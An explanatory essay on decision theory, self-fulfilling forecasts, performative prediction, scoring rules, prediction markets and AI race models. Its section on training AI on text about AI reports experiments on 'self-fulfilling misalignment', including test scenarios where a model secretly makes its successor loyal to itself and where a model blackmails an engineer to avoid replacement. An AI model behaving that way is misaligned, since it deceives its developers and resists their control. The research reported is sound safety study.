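Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and treat dollars as utility. Evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey's 1965 theory exemplifies, weights each payoff by the probability of the state given the act:

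- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

By this calculation the person should take one box, and the same is true for any predictor with accuracy above 50.05%.

Under causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what the act can bring about. The money is already in the box or it isn't, so the probability that it is there, q, must be the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

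*Supposition and Choice* (Collins 1996) uses a picture from Bas van Fraassen to show how the two calculations differ. Each way the world might be is a point on a table, with mud spread more thickly over the likelier points. To suppose that you take one box, an evidential theorist wipes away all the mud where you take both. Most of the mud that remains is where the box contains the million. A causal theorist instead slides each bit of the mud where you take both to the nearest point where you take one. The box has the same contents at that point, so the million becomes no likelier.

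People who favour taking one box point out that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the setup rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial reconciliation, on which it is rational, before the prediction is made, to become the kind of person who takes one box, even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

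If the predictor studies people's settled preferences, then having the right preferences yesterday helped put the million in the box, but choosing one box today does not. The two-factor rule leaves out the effect of those earlier preferences because that effect runs through the predictor's forecast and not through the person's own choice.

Predictors this good may not exist, but more ordinary situations have the same structure. For example, two people who think alike may each have to decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. Each one's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate, but it doesn't influence the other's choice.

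### The smoking gene and the "tickle" defence

In a medical version of the puzzle, usually known as the smoking lesion, the evidence of bad news is a desire. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes a world in which smoking does not cause lung cancer, but a gene both causes the cancer and makes people enjoy cigarettes. Should someone who would enjoy smoking abstain?

Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 carry the gene. Half the carriers will get cancer, and nobody else will.

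| | Carriers | Non-carriers | Share with the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crave cigarettes and smoke | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| Crave cigarettes and abstain | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| No craving, don't smoke | 40 | 640 | 6% |

Of the 240 smokers, 25% will get cancer, compared with about 5% of the 760 non-smokers. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100, a simple evidential calculation gives 1 − 25 = −24 for smoking and about −5 for abstaining, so it favours abstaining. But abstaining doesn't prevent cancer, because it can't remove the gene. A causal calculation therefore uses the same chance of cancer for both acts, and smoking comes out ahead by 1.

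Most philosophers who have written about the case think the causal answer is right. Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that evidential decision theory, properly applied, gives the same answer. The gene can influence a deliberate choice only by influencing what the person believes and wants. Someone who already knows that she craves cigarettes therefore learns nothing more about her genes by choosing to smoke. In the table, half the people with cravings carry the gene, whether or not they smoke. Once she takes her craving into account, her chance of cancer is 25% either way, and smoking scores higher, at −24 against −25 for not smoking.

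In symbols, let A be the act, C the common cause (the gene) and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells's assumption is that

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

If the agent is certain of T, T can be dropped from the conditions, which leaves P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A), and the act (A) is no longer evidence about the gene (C).

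The argument is called the tickle defence after a variant of Newcomb's problem in which people feel a tickle in the little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Because the tickle or its absence already tells them whether the million is there, their choice gives them no further evidence. Eells argued that even without a literal tickle, people can observe their own desires. In Newcomb's problem too, an agent who knows the beliefs and desires that the predictor relied on learns nothing more about the million from her choice, and so should take both boxes.

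The craving still predicts the cancer, though it doesn't cause it. A person who notices the craving should raise her credence that she has the gene from 20% to 50%. But if a drug company gave cravings to people chosen at random, they would be no more likely to have the gene than before.

### Where the defence breaks down

The table suits Eells's argument because it assumes that people with cravings smoke at the same rate with or without the gene. Suppose instead that the gene makes cravings stronger, and that people can tell they have a craving but not exactly how strong it is. Suppose also that 150 of the 160 carriers with cravings smoke, but only 90 of the 160 non-carriers with cravings do. A woman with a craving then has a 62.5% chance of carrying the gene if she smokes and a 12.5% chance if she abstains. Her choice is evidence of how strong her craving is, so under evidential decision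 theory she should again abstain.

A commenter on the online forum post *The Smoking Lesion* gives the extreme case. In it, the lesion causes a desire strong enough to make people smoke, everyone with such a desire smokes, and people can tell whether their desire is strong enough only by seeing what they do.

David Lewis and John Pollock objected more generally that a theory of rational choice should advise people who don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them. Paul Horwich added that someone might know her desires and still be unsure how they lead to her decision, in which case she learns something from the decision.

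Simon Huttegger's version of the defence, which Khan examines, is meant to meet this kind of objection. The agent doesn't need to know her own mind at the start, because she learns it as she deliberates. Huttegger borrows a model from Brian Skyrms in which she has a probability for each act. She works out which act has the higher expected utility and becomes more inclined towards it, at a rate proportional to the difference. Her changing inclinations are evidence about what a good predictor has foreseen, so she recalculates continuously. In Newcomb's problem this process ends with her deciding to take both boxes, but Huttegger accepts that it may not if the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions.

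Khan tries the method on another problem. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down where he will go, and he predicts very reliably where she will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Survival adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
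| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, simple evidential reasoning gives staying an expected value of 0.1 and fleeing −0.9. Tereza will almost certainly die either way, and staying spares her the journey. Causal reasoning doesn't give her a stable choice. Fleeing is better only if she thinks the probability that Death will be in Damascus is above 0.55. But leaning towards staying gives her reason to expect him in Damascus, and leaning towards fleeing gives her reason to expect him in Aleppo. Some causal theorists conclude that she should choose at random, with a probability of fleeing slightly under one half.

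Khan proves that in Newcomb's problem, deliberation leads the agent to take both boxes however self-knowledge builds up along the way. In Death in Damascus, the result depends on how self-knowledge builds up, and under a plausible version of the process, evidential and causal decision theory don't reliably agree. So the defence reconciles the two theories in Newcomb's problem but not in general.

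Arif Ahmed defends evidential decision theory but rejects the reconciliation. In *Causation and Decision* (2010), he argues that sophisticated tickle defences produce unacceptable instability even when the right action is obvious. Howard Sobel, who favoured causal decision theory, objected that when the defence does give the right advice, it gives it for the wrong reason. A smoker in Khan's imaginary world is entitled to smoke because smoking doesn't cause cancer, without having to examine her cravings first.

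### Predicting one's own choice

Skyrms's and Huttegger's models assign an agent probabilities for acts she is still choosing between. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought this was a mistake, because "deliberation crowds out prediction". In his view, someone who is still deciding whether to call a doctor regards both options as open and has no degree of belief, not even a vague one, about which she will take. If Levi is right, Newcomb's problem is badly posed, and the agent in these models doesn't have the probabilities they start from.

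Wolfgang Spohn reached a similar view in the 1970s by thinking about bets. Credence is often measured by the odds at which a person would bet. Suppose a patient says there is a 20% chance that she will call the doctor. A ticket that pays £1,000 if she calls should then be worth £200 to her. But if someone sells her the ticket at that price, she can call the doctor and collect the money. Her decision to buy depends on whether the winnings make the call worth her while, so the price doesn't measure a belief she had beforehand.

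James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, accepts that such bets interfere with what they measure, as a warm thermometer heats the liquid around it. He thinks this is a reason to stop measuring these beliefs with bets, but not to conclude that people lack them. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), whose title reverses Levi's slogan, also defends the rationality of predicting one's own choice while making it.

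The dispute matters more for evidential decision theory than for causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory requires the probability of a state given an act, which is usually defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A), where P(A) is the agent's probability for her own act. Causal decision theory doesn't require P(A), although Joyce's version allows it.

Joyce also explains why predicting one's own choice differs from predicting someone else's. He holds that an agent who regards herself as free doesn't have to match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had before deciding. The indifferent patient, for example, calls a doctor one time in five. If she now decides to call, she can be nearly certain that she will, because her decision is new evidence and also causes the call. A receptionist who knows only how often she has called in the past should still put the probability at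 0.2.

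## Forecasts and expectations that change what they predict

A belief about an outcome can change its probability if it leads someone to act differently. In the late nineteenth century, the philosopher William James gave the example of a climber in the Alps whose only way out is a dangerous leap he has never tried. If he is confident, he jumps with all his strength and will probably land safely, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, then jumps in despair and falls. James thought the climber would be wise to believe he can make the leap, because the belief makes him more likely to succeed.

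Suppose a climber's chance of survival is 0.9 if he is 90% confident that he will survive and 0.3 if he is 30% confident. Either level of confidence is accurate if he holds it, so both satisfy Lewis's Principal Principle, the rule that people should match their credence to the chance. Unlike a wishful thinker, he can therefore let his wish to live decide between them without falling into error.

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, with the example of a bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They hurry to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, it fails. The rumour is false at first, but once enough people believe it, even a depositor who knows the bank is sound has good reason to withdraw. None of the depositors wants the bank to fail, but their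 wish to keep their savings, combined with the rumour, makes it fail and leaves nearly all of them worse off.

A belief, like a preference, can affect an outcome only if it changes what people do and their actions affect the outcome. If the government insures deposits, a rumour that a bank will fail gives people little reason to withdraw their money. Even if they do, the bank will survive if the central bank lends it all the cash it needs. Similarly, confidence would not enable James's climber to jump a twenty-metre gap.

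### When a public forecast can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change how people behave, and so would change the economy it was meant to predict. In a modern example from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and fill it up.

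Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on elections, answered Morgenstern in 1954. They argued that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction. Let y be the published forecast and R(y) the chance of the event once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if y = R(y), which makes y a fixed point of R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one fixed point exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance jump.

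The proof uses the difference R(y) − y. This difference is at least zero when y is 0, because a chance can't be negative, and at most zero when y is 1, because a chance can't exceed 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some y from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

The table gives three invented events. Donors give more to a charity appeal if they expect it to reach its target. Drivers avoid a road if they expect a jam. People come to a street party only if they expect enough others to come.

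| Event | Chance after a forecast of y | Chance if forecast is 0 | Chance if forecast is 1 | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal reaches its target | 0.2 + 0.5y | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Traffic jam | 0.9 − 0.6y | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5625 |
| Party goes ahead | 3y² − 2y³ | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |

A forecaster who doesn't know R might publish the frequency observed after the last forecast as the next one. For a series of similar appeals, starting from a forecast of 0, this gives 20%, 30%, 35% and so on, halving the distance to 40% each time. For the jam, starting from a forecast of 90%, it gives 36%, then about 68%, 49% and 61%. These forecasts overshoot by less each time and settle at 56.25%, even though forecasting a jam makes one less likely.

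For the party, by contrast, a forecast of 40% leads to a chance of 35%, then 28%, 20% and 10%, and so on towards zero. A forecast of 60% leads to 65%, then 72%, 80% and 90%, and so on towards certainty. A forecast of exactly 50% is correct but unstable, because any small error grows. The slope of R explains the difference. Near a fixed point, an error shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is outside that range. The slope for the party is 1.5 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

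### Choosing between correct forecasts

Someone who wants the appeal to succeed can raise its chance from 40% to 70% by publishing a forecast of 100%, but that forecast is 30 points too high, and donors who notice may ignore the next one. With the party, a forecaster can bring about the preferred outcome and still be accurate. The party will go ahead if the organiser announces that it certainly will, and it won't if the only forecaster is a neighbour who dreads the noise and announces that it certainly won't. Since either forecast would be accurate, the forecaster's preference can determine which one is published, and so whether the party's probability is 0% or 100%.

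This requires people to care a great deal about what others will do and to believe this particular forecast. If the organiser and the neighbour both publish forecasts, the result depends on which of them people trust.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a less extreme version of Merton's bank. A newspaper publishes the probability p of a run, and readers' reactions make the true probability

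p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is correct at 10%, 60% and 90%. By the slope test, 60% is unstable and the other two are stable. An editor who wants the bank to survive can publish 10%, and one who has bet against its shares can publish 90%. Both would be telling the truth, although the bank is far more likely to fail if the forecast is 90%.

### Learning and steering

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem, which they call performative prediction. Their models make a separate prediction for each person, such as which video a visitor to a website will watch. Using a model changes what people do, and therefore the data it is later applied to.

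Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can therefore succeed in two ways. The error of a new model after its release is the sum of two parts:

error after release = error on today's data + change in error because the release alters the data

A system can reduce its prediction error by learning, which means fitting current data better, or by steering, which means changing the data so that the error falls. For example, a video platform can learn that a viewer likes cooking programmes, but it steers the viewer if it shows so many of them that the viewer watches little else and becomes easier to predict. A platform can also steer people towards whatever suits its business, so how much its owners' preferences affect what people watch depends on its power over its users.

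The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on data collected since its last release. If people react weakly enough to the model's predictions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning that no other model would do better on the data produced by using it. But a different model might have produced different data and predicted that data better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while a stable model is in use contain no evidence against it.

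In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Juan Carlos Perdomo, who founded the field with colleagues in 2020, examines how bad such a result can be. He first proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them. If forecasts are calibrated, events given a 30% chance, for example, happen 30% of the time. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had shown only that a correct forecast exists, and their proof needed R to be continuous. Perdomo's method needs neither continuity nor prior knowledge of R, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows.

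The method works without continuity because it allows the forecaster to randomise. Suppose drivers ignore any forecast of a jam below 50%, which makes the chance of a jam 80%, and avoid the road at 50% or above, which makes it 20%. No single forecast is correct. But a forecaster who announces 49% on a random half of days and 50% on the rest will see jams on half of all days, which is within half a point of the average forecast. Anyone who separated the two kinds of day would find jams on 80% of the 49% days and 20% of the 50% days, so Perdomo defines success relative to a chosen set of tests.

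Perdomo then proves that calibrated forecasts can still be very poor. In the street party example, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated because half of such parties go ahead, but it doesn't help anyone tell which ones will. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have been right every time. By the standard measure, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, 50% is the worst forecast anyone could publish about the party. A record of calibrated forecasts is therefore not evidence that people have ended up with the best available outcome, or even the most predictable one.

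### Paying forecasters to be honest

A forecaster may also have a motive to change the outcome. Organisations can pay forecasters by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecast earns the most on average. The quadratic rule, for example, imposes a penalty of (y − x)², where y is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Honesty is guaranteed to earn the most only if the forecast doesn't affect the event.

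For the charity appeal, the honest forecast of 40% has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24. If the forecaster publishes 0% instead, the chance of success falls to 20% and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 1², or 0.20. The forecaster therefore does better by publishing a false forecast that hurts the appeal, even without disliking the charity. Near-certain events are easier to predict, so the rule rewards making the event less uncertain.

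Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses a family of cases, including this one, in which the chance drifts towards the forecast. Under any strictly proper rule, the forecaster gains by exaggerating, unless the honest forecast is 50%. If confident forecasts instead make themselves less likely to come true, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems sure to win, the forecaster gains by sounding less certain than the facts justify.

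Chan proposes auditing forecasters and fining them for dishonesty. In the appeal example, if the expected fine for a forecast of y is (k/2)(y − 0.4)², the forecaster's best choice is 0.4 − 0.1/k, which is 30% when k is 1 and 39% when k is 10. Paying the forecaster a flat fee, so that only the fine depends on the forecast, would make 40% the best choice. But an auditor needs a way to tell what the honest forecast was, and Chan accepts that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

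Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is correct but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly correct unless it lies at an extreme. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. If the event has only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a correct one. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this.

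Some methods work better because they don't reward forecasters for influencing the outcome. One method adjusts each forecast to fit the results of the last, as in the series of appeals. Another is a prediction market, where traders can profit by closing any gap they notice between the price and the resulting probability of the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that these methods end at or near fixed points.

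Even an honest forecaster may have no reason to prefer a good fixed point to a bad one. In the bank example, correct forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty, 0.09. A forecaster who cares only about the score would be indifferent between a bank that will probably survive and one that will probably fail. Any preference for the bank's survival has to come from outside the scoring rule.

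### Elections and prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens, so they commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60% probability. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that such prices can influence events because they are public. For example, many donors may privately suspect that a candidate is failing but hesitate to act alone. When the price falls, they all see the same bad sign, and each knows that the others have seen it. If they then stop giving, the candidate's position gets worse.

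A forecast of victory can also make victory less likely, because the apparent winner's supporters may not bother to vote while the other side works harder. Simon considered both possibilities in 1954, calling them bandwagon and underdog effects. Since they push in opposite directions, a forecast could change many people's behaviour and still leave the result almost unchanged.

The evidence that forecasts have large effects on voters is weak. Nechepurenko cites research by David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra, which found that public forecasts had mixed effects that varied with context and were often overstated. Journalists, donors and party officials seem to pay more attention to market prices than ordinary voters do. Markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and forecasts that October gave Hillary Clinton an 84 to 90% chance. Both lost, and complacency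 among their supporters may have contributed, but an event with a 75% chance fails to happen a quarter of the time anyway.

After Joe Biden's poor debate in June 2024, the price of a contract on his withdrawal from the American presidential race rose on the Polymarket exchange from about 19% to 50% within roughly a day. He withdrew in July, but the sequence doesn't show that the price affected his decision, because donors and party leaders had also watched the debate and had polls and private conversations to go on.

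Nechepurenko proposes an index for judging which price movements are likely to influence people. It multiplies measures of whether the price keeps moving in the same direction, whether traders agree, and whether many traders are involved. The debate raised the price of a Trump victory by 11 cents, but only 2 cents of that remained four hours later, and that movement scores about 0.15. The attempt on Trump's life in July also raised the price by 11 cents, but that rise lasted, and it scores about 0.68.

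These scores are partly guesswork. The data did not include the concentration of traders, so Nechepurenko assumed a moderate figure for each event, and judged agreement among traders from general patterns. The index also measures the Trump contract, so the price reversal after the debate doesn't show that the separate signal about Biden's withdrawal was weak. The paper doesn't test whether donors or journalists reacted more strongly to high-scoring events, and Nechepurenko says the size of the effect is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need something that moved the price without changing anything else about the campaign.

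Nechepurenko thinks the evidence is strongest in finance, where traders respond to prices quickly and visibly. In April 2024, after a report of high inflation, the market's probability of a June cut in American interest rates fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and firms used the new figure in their plans. But the inflation report would have made a cut less likely even without a market, so this example also shows that people use the forecasts, but not that the forecasts changed the central bank's decision.

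A prediction market's price can be influential without being accurate. Nechepurenko reports a comparison by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of the share of 2024 election markets that predicted better than chance. It was 93% on PredictIt, a small exchange that limited how much each person could bet, 78% on Kalshi, and 67% on Polymarket, the largest and most widely quoted. Other researchers prefer to test whether someone betting on a market's forecasts would make money against statistical models, and markets do well on that test.

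### Training AI on text about AI

Language models learn by predicting text. Much of that text is about AI, and a good deal of it describes machines that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model asked to act as an AI assistant will behave the way its training text describes AIs behaving. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the people responsible for the system intend. Although researchers can't rerun an election with a different forecast, they can test for this effect by training the same model twice on different text.

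Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove most text about AI, about 9% of documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including mock news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents described AIs misbehaving in one version and behaving well in the other.

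The researchers then gave each version 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and each had thousands of synthetic documents describing situations like the one in the question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

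All four models then went through the same post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer. The figures after post-training come from tests in which the researchers told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
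|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Extra misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Extra well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. Removing text about AI also helped, though much less. These results fit the idea that a model comes to behave as its training text describes.

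The documents about misbehaving AI fit this pattern less well. Training on them raised the share of misaligned answers by only six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on these documents gave misaligned answers 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make it easier to identify and remove that behaviour in post-training.

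Timing made a large difference. When the researchers added misbehaving documents only in the last 1% of training, the share of misaligned answers to article questions rose to 74%, then fell to 43% after post-training. This took about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding such documents throughout. Well-behaved documents added at the same stage cut the share to 1%, and it rose to 9% after post-training. These results don't fit a simple account in which more text about an AI behaviour produces more of that behaviour.

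Long stories with good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much worse than the documents about specific high-stakes situations. The stories may have contained too little about AI per page, or the other documents may have worked well partly because they resembled the test. The documents about well-behaved AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely.

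### What the multiple-choice answers measure

A model that picked answers at random would choose the misaligned one half the time. The ordinary model's 45% and the 51% after adding the first batch of documents about misbehaviour are both close to that, so they are weak evidence that either ordinary text about AI or those added documents gave a model a tendency to misbehave. The 74% from late training is much better evidence that text can produce such a tendency, and the 9% is good evidence that text can produce the opposite one.

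The test measures a model's answers about which of two described actions an AI would take, not what the model would do if it could send emails, run programs and pursue a goal over many steps. Tice and colleagues chose models too small to be tested on such tasks so that they could train several versions. They trained each version once and estimated the uncertainty by varying the wording of the questions and the order of the answers. Their estimate therefore leaves out how much the results would differ if they trained the same model again.

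The filtering result also has more than one explanation, because the keyword list removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as alarming stories. The filtered model may have improved because it no longer predicted that AIs would misbehave, or because it had learned little about AIs and drew on descriptions of people instead.

### Later experiments

The closest replication is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents that show good behavior, another on the same number that show misbehavior, and the third on neither. All three then learned to solve math and coding problems by trial and error, with no separate safety training.

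On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. That order did not hold in more realistic tests. In most conversation tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs, the copy trained on bad examples did best. In tests that involved carrying out tasks, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misbehaviour, whether it shows good or bad examples, may make the subject more prominent and so help the model learn to avoid misbehaving later.

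Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more success with a different mixture. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they combined fictional stories about admirable AIs with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. In a test where a model can avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later training by trial and error.

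Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the unfamiliar name led the model to fall back on a general picture of AIs learned from stories. That supports the self-fulfilling account, but more direct training reduced misbehaviour at least as well as training on fiction did. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour to an average of about 1% across three tests.

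Experiments have given different results on when to add such text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about a tenth of their training documents, written as an assistant reflecting on each document in light of a set of values. Models of up to 3 billion parameters made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the comments were included from the start of training, but not when they were added only near the end. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one. But adding the comments late worked as well or better for helping models resist users who try to trick them into giving harmful help. Minder and colleagues had the model practise the desired character in its own voice, which may explain why their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues, whose documents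 mostly described other AIs.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that the effect of such training carried over inconsistently to behaviour the documents did not demonstrate, and that later training on small amounts of conflicting data could override it. *Social Priors* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents about the people who use AI changed how far a model trusted and cooperated with others, so text can shape what a model expects of people as well as of AIs.

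Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind, whose 2025 essay drew attention to the problem, called self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* is more sceptical. The group has a stake in the answer because it writes scenarios about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues drew some of their questions from its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. The group accepts that the effect can occur, but thinks this usually happens only when the prophecy is very prominent in training and little later training corrects it. It also argues that anything one group writes is "a drop in the ocean" among all the text that models learn from.

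The quantities in the experiment support this last argument. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about misbehaving AI throughout training, roughly as much text as 40,000 long novels, and this raised the misaligned share by six percentage points. Adding half a billion tokens at the end of training had a much larger effect, but the company that trains the model controls what goes last, not someone who writes a novel or a warning about AI.

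## How many people's preferences combine into one outcome

When many people influence an outcome, its probability depends on how their choices combine as well as what each of them wants. One vote barely changes a national election, and one novel about friendly AI barely changes what a model learns from millions of other texts. An outcome that nearly everyone dislikes can therefore still be likely.

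### A race that neither side wants

Suppose two companies are developing a dangerous technology, and each can either race or hold back. The table gives the utility of each result to one company, and the same table applies to its rival with the roles swapped.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who predicted that both would hold back because both prefer that outcome would be wrong.

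Now suppose that each company also dislikes racing in itself, perhaps because its staff think it is wrong, and subtract an amount c from its utility whenever it races. Racing is now worth 4 − c if the rival holds back and 1 − c if the rival races. If c is 0.9, racing is still better by 0.1 whatever the rival does, so both companies race. If c is 1.1, holding back is better by 0.1, so both hold back. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore doesn't change the outcome, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 does.

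Both companies need a c above 1. If only one has it, that company holds back and gets 0 while its rival races alone and gets 4.

A company can dislike the result of a race without disliking the act of racing. Suppose that if either company races, both face a disaster that lowers each one's payoff by D. If its rival races, a company gets 1 − D by racing and −D by holding back, so racing is better by 1 however large D is. If its rival holds back, the company gets 4 − D by racing and 3 by holding back, so holding back is better when D is above 1. In that case the game has two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both hold back. Each company will do what it expects the other to do, and fear of the disaster can't determine which outcome they reach.

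*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. In its model, the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect either side's decision, so both race as if the risk didn't exist. But this is true only if the catastrophe is just as likely with one racer as with two. If a second racer adds to the risk, holding back reduces it, and a company that fears the catastrophe enough will hold back even if its rival doesn't.

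*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, for example, the best response to a rival who held back would be to hold back too.

### Agreements, verification and repeated play

A promise to hold back doesn't change the numbers in the table, so each company still gains by breaking it. A penalty for breaking it works like c. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and the fine is F, the expected penalty for racing is qF, which must exceed 1 to deter it. With a fine of 4, inspectors must catch more than a quarter of cheats, and if the fine is 1 or less, even catching every cheat isn't enough.

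Companies that meet repeatedly can punish each other for racing without a fine. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races forever. Let δ be the probability of another round. Holding back throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Racing now is worth 4 in this round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more.

If it takes two rounds to notice cheating, the cheater gets 4 twice and δ has to be at least 0.58, so late detection makes restraint harder to sustain. Even with repetition, the bad outcome is still possible, because a company that expects its rival to race in every round should race too. Repetition also doesn't help if one side can win so completely that there is no next round.

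### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus s, builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

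Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams take full precautions. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own.

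The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race with μ = 2. It gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity is a preference about who wins, and it strongly affects the risk of disaster. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving enmity cuts that risk from 60% to 20%. There is also a threshold at an enmity of 0.4, where the risk reaches zero and reducing enmity further makes no difference.

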